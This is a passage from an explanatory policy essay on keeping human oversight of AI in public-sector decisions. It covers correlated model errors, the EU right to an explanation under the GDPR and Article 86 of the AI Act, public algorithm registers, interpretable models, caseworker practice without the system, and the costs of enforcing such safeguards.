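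Buying the second system from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

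Suppose 10% of an agency's explanations are wrong, and a second system catches 80% of errors it doesn't share. If it shares none, 2% of explanations remain wrong and undetected. If it shares 60% of them and misses all of those, the figure is 6.8%:

0.10 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.068

Using independent or competing systems therefore meets the objection only under fairly demanding conditions. The second system must make different mistakes, be run for someone with a reason to find the first system's mistakes, and have access to the same records. A person should also be able to verify its findings. A charity that runs its own system for claimants might meet all of these conditions, provided the agency hands over complete files. The check fails if the records are falsified, because both systems will then produce matching results.

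### Four measures compared

Even the best reading tools depend on material that agencies won't always supply voluntarily. Less precise AI advice can protect skills, targeted audits can correct known problems, and trading pauses can give people time to respond, but none of these gives the cannery worker the reason she was refused. The measures below differ in whom they help and in how much is known about their effects.

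| Measure | What it mainly protects | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to an explanation | Understanding and contesting a single decision | Staff time and disputes over secrecy | Access to files gets errors corrected; the newest right is untested |
| Public register of algorithms | Steering, by telling outsiders what exists | Small | Early registers were very incomplete |
| Models simple enough to read | Understanding and steering | Accuracy, for some tasks | Often as accurate, but readers still miss errors |
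| Practice without the system | Steering, by keeping a way back | Staff time | Suggestive results from aviation; untested in benefits agencies |

### A right to an explanation

Few people would go as far as the customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did over a phone contract for €10 a month. A mobile operator refused her the contract because she had failed an automated credit check, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. She won a court order requiring the credit agency to give her meaningful information about how it had profiled her. The dispute that reached the EU's Court of Justice was about enforcing that order, according to the court's judgment.

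The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation of an automated decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it. According to datenrecht.ch's summary of the ruling, the company has to tell her which of her data it used and how. A formula or a list of every computing step isn't enough. The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Language models are bad at describing how different data would have changed their own results, so an agency that uses one should find out by running it again on altered versions of her file.

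The ruling also requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests in each case. Such a rule could have helped Houston's teachers. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that the requirement to weigh each case rules out Austria's blanket exemption for trade secrets.

The special protections in the EU's data protection law cover decisions that a machine makes alone, so the law is weaker when a caseworker makes the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to fill that gap by giving people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that assess claims for essential public benefits. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations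 that use high-risk systems, says that the duty to explain falls on them rather than on the developer.

The date the right takes effect is unclear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amending law known as the AI Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026) did not postpone Article 86. But it did postpone the rules that determine which of these systems are high-risk. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in areas such as employment, education and essential services. On its face, the right already applies, but it depends on a category that does not yet have legal effect. A claimant who invoked Article 86 today would probably face a dispute over whether it covers her.

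Some people will wait longer, because public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems they already use comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. Digital Policy Alert also records a grace period for the separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Someone who doesn't know that a model was used is unlikely to ask for an explanation of its role.

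Article 86 is too new for useful compliance data. The best evidence on a related right comes from American credit reports, which people can inspect and dispute. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) covers 1,001 consumers who checked their reports with a coach's help. About 26% found a potentially important error, 21% got a report changed, and 13% saw a credit score change as a result. These people corrected their files without learning how the scoring formula worked, so the study supports access to records more than explanations. People without a coach would presumably correct fewer errors.

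If an officer spends ten minutes after each refusal rerunning altered versions of the claimant's file, an agency with 50,000 refusals a year needs about five extra full-time staff. If officers do this only on request and one claimant in twenty asks, the work takes about 420 hours a year, but the other nineteen learn nothing from it, and they may include the people least able to contest a refusal.

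### Public registers

A register of algorithms lists the systems that public bodies use, with details such as their purpose, their data and the office responsible. Journalists, legislators and lawyers can use it to work out what to ask about, though it won't get anyone's refusal overturned. An accurate entry for the Dutch tax authorities' risk model would have listed citizenship among its factors.

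A public register of AI systems depends on agencies filling it in. The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 public bodies for *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024). These bodies reported 433 AI systems, some experimental, but only 5% were in the national register, which was then voluntary. The British government made records in its register mandatory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), counted only 33 published records by January 2025. Both registers have grown since.

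The EU plans a public database of high-risk systems. A developer that believes its system belongs on the high-risk list but poses little risk must still register it. The developer originally also had to include a short summary of its reasons, but the AI Omnibus deleted that requirement. The change saves companies very little work and removes the information an outsider would most want to check.

Registers also tend to describe how a system's owner intends people to use it. An entry that reads "supports caseworkers" could describe a tool they consult once a month or one they never overrule. One more line could state how often caseworkers reject the tool's recommendations and the median time they spend reviewing them. Researchers have mostly not tested whether registers lead agencies to improve or drop systems.

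### Models simple enough to read

Some researchers would forbid unreadable models in important decisions. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) makes this case, arguing that any explanation of a complex model has to leave something out, since an explanation that matched it perfectly would be the model itself. Rudin also argues that simple models often predict just as well when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. The paper gives a complete three-rule model for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

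That model is about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret tool some American courts use. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) with a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions. It matched COMPAS's accuracy of about 65%, although COMPAS can draw on 137 facts about a person. That accuracy is not impressive, which may be why such simple models can match it. In the credit data that Blattner and colleagues studied, however, a simple formula predicted repayment noticeably worse than the complex scores did.

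France has had a limited rule of this kind since 2018, when its Constitutional Council decided that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. The body must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled her case. The word "solely" leaves a familiar loophole, because an agency can add a caseworker who approves every result.

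People also have to pay attention to a readable model to catch its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how well people use such models in experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that was either simple or complicated, with its workings either visible or hidden. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Estimating an apartment's price differs from reviewing a claim, but a legislature that requires simple models shouldn't assume that officials will catch the models' errors.

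A short formula can't extract facts from a payslip or a doctor's letter, but an agency could use a language model for that step and then apply a written rule to decide the case. For example, the model could extract the number of weeks worked and show where in the file it found each one. The model would remain opaque, but its only output would be a count that a worker could compare with her own payslips. This arrangement suits rules about dates and amounts better than judgements such as whether a parent is neglecting a child.

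### Practice without the system

A minister can withdraw a model only if somebody can do the work without it. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that people need this ability even if the AI performs every task perfectly, because a perfect tool can't determine what the task should be. Yao adds that being able to reject a system is of little use unless people can also rebuild the practice it replaced. The argument is conceptual and does not establish how much practice is enough.

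*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, November 2026) suggests making such understanding an engineering requirement. Designers would specify who needs to understand what, and why, and test that understanding separately from whether the system's output is correct. One of the paper's five design patterns spreads expertise over several people and tests whether others could take over from them. Another has people learn by working in parallel with the AI. At the cannery worker's agency, the requirement might be that any six caseworkers can assess a seasonal worker's claim unaided and explain the result to a tribunal.

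Zhu and colleagues worked through two hypothetical cases, one about a new energy technology and one about public investment, and write that these don't show that the approach works. They also warn that a test may reward rehearsed answers. But their argument gives an agency a reason to pay for staff to practice even when its model makes fewer mistakes than they do, because staff would still need to understand the work to judge whether the agency has the right goals.

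The closest practical evidence comes from airline pilots. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 pilots in *Flying the Needles* (2016) and found that those with more recent practice flew more accurately by hand. The pilots weren't randomly assigned different amounts of practice, so this doesn't prove that extra practice would have helped the others. Casner's study suggests that office staff should practise reasoning as well as routine tasks, for example by deciding what evidence a claim needs instead of just filling in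 the forms.

The agency described earlier receives 1,200 claims a day and has kept 30 caseworkers, each of whom can decide 12. If staff decided 5% of claims by hand for practice, they would handle 60 a day. That would occupy five caseworkers full time, or all 30 for one day in six. If staff make mistakes on 6% of claims and the model on 2%, this would also add about two wrong decisions a day. The agency could avoid most of these by running the model after the caseworker has decided and having a colleague examine every disagreement. It would also learn where the model goes wrong, which it can't learn from claims that only the model has assessed. No trial has yet shown how much practice staff need for a benefits office to remain able to take its work back.

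### When a safeguard costs too much

Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring human influence, because people can't protect it if they don't notice they are losing it. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. To protect human influence, they propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue to fund human participation, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They would also require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can deal with law, science and public institutions on their own.

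Kulveit and colleagues don't expect limits on AI to hold indefinitely, so they regard them mostly as stopgaps, though possibly important ones. The more value people lose by obeying a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and a country that accepts the loss may fall behind those that don't. Suppose a law requiring readable models costs a bank $3 million a year in extra bad loans. If regulators catch an offender one year in ten and fine it $10 million, the bank expects to pay $1 million a year for breaking the law, which is less than it would lose by complying. To remove that advantage, regulators would have to catch it at least three years in ten or triple the fine.

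Organisations may fail to meet a disclosure requirement even when publishing the information costs little. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an audit for bias. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply. American agencies have the same freedom when they decide whether an output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Employers may also avoid publishing an audit because an unfavourable one might bring lawsuits.

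A government has the most freedom before it buys an AI system. It can refuse one with almost no disruption then, because its caseworkers are still there and no contract has begun. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many state leaders decide how to use AI without first asking whether to use it.

Once a system is in use, regulators could rely less on agencies' own reports by testing staff directly. An inspector could arrive unannounced, pick 20 of that morning's claims, and ask staff to decide them without the model and explain each result. An agency could prepare only by keeping people who know how to do the work, since the test would involve no definitions to dispute or forms to fill in.
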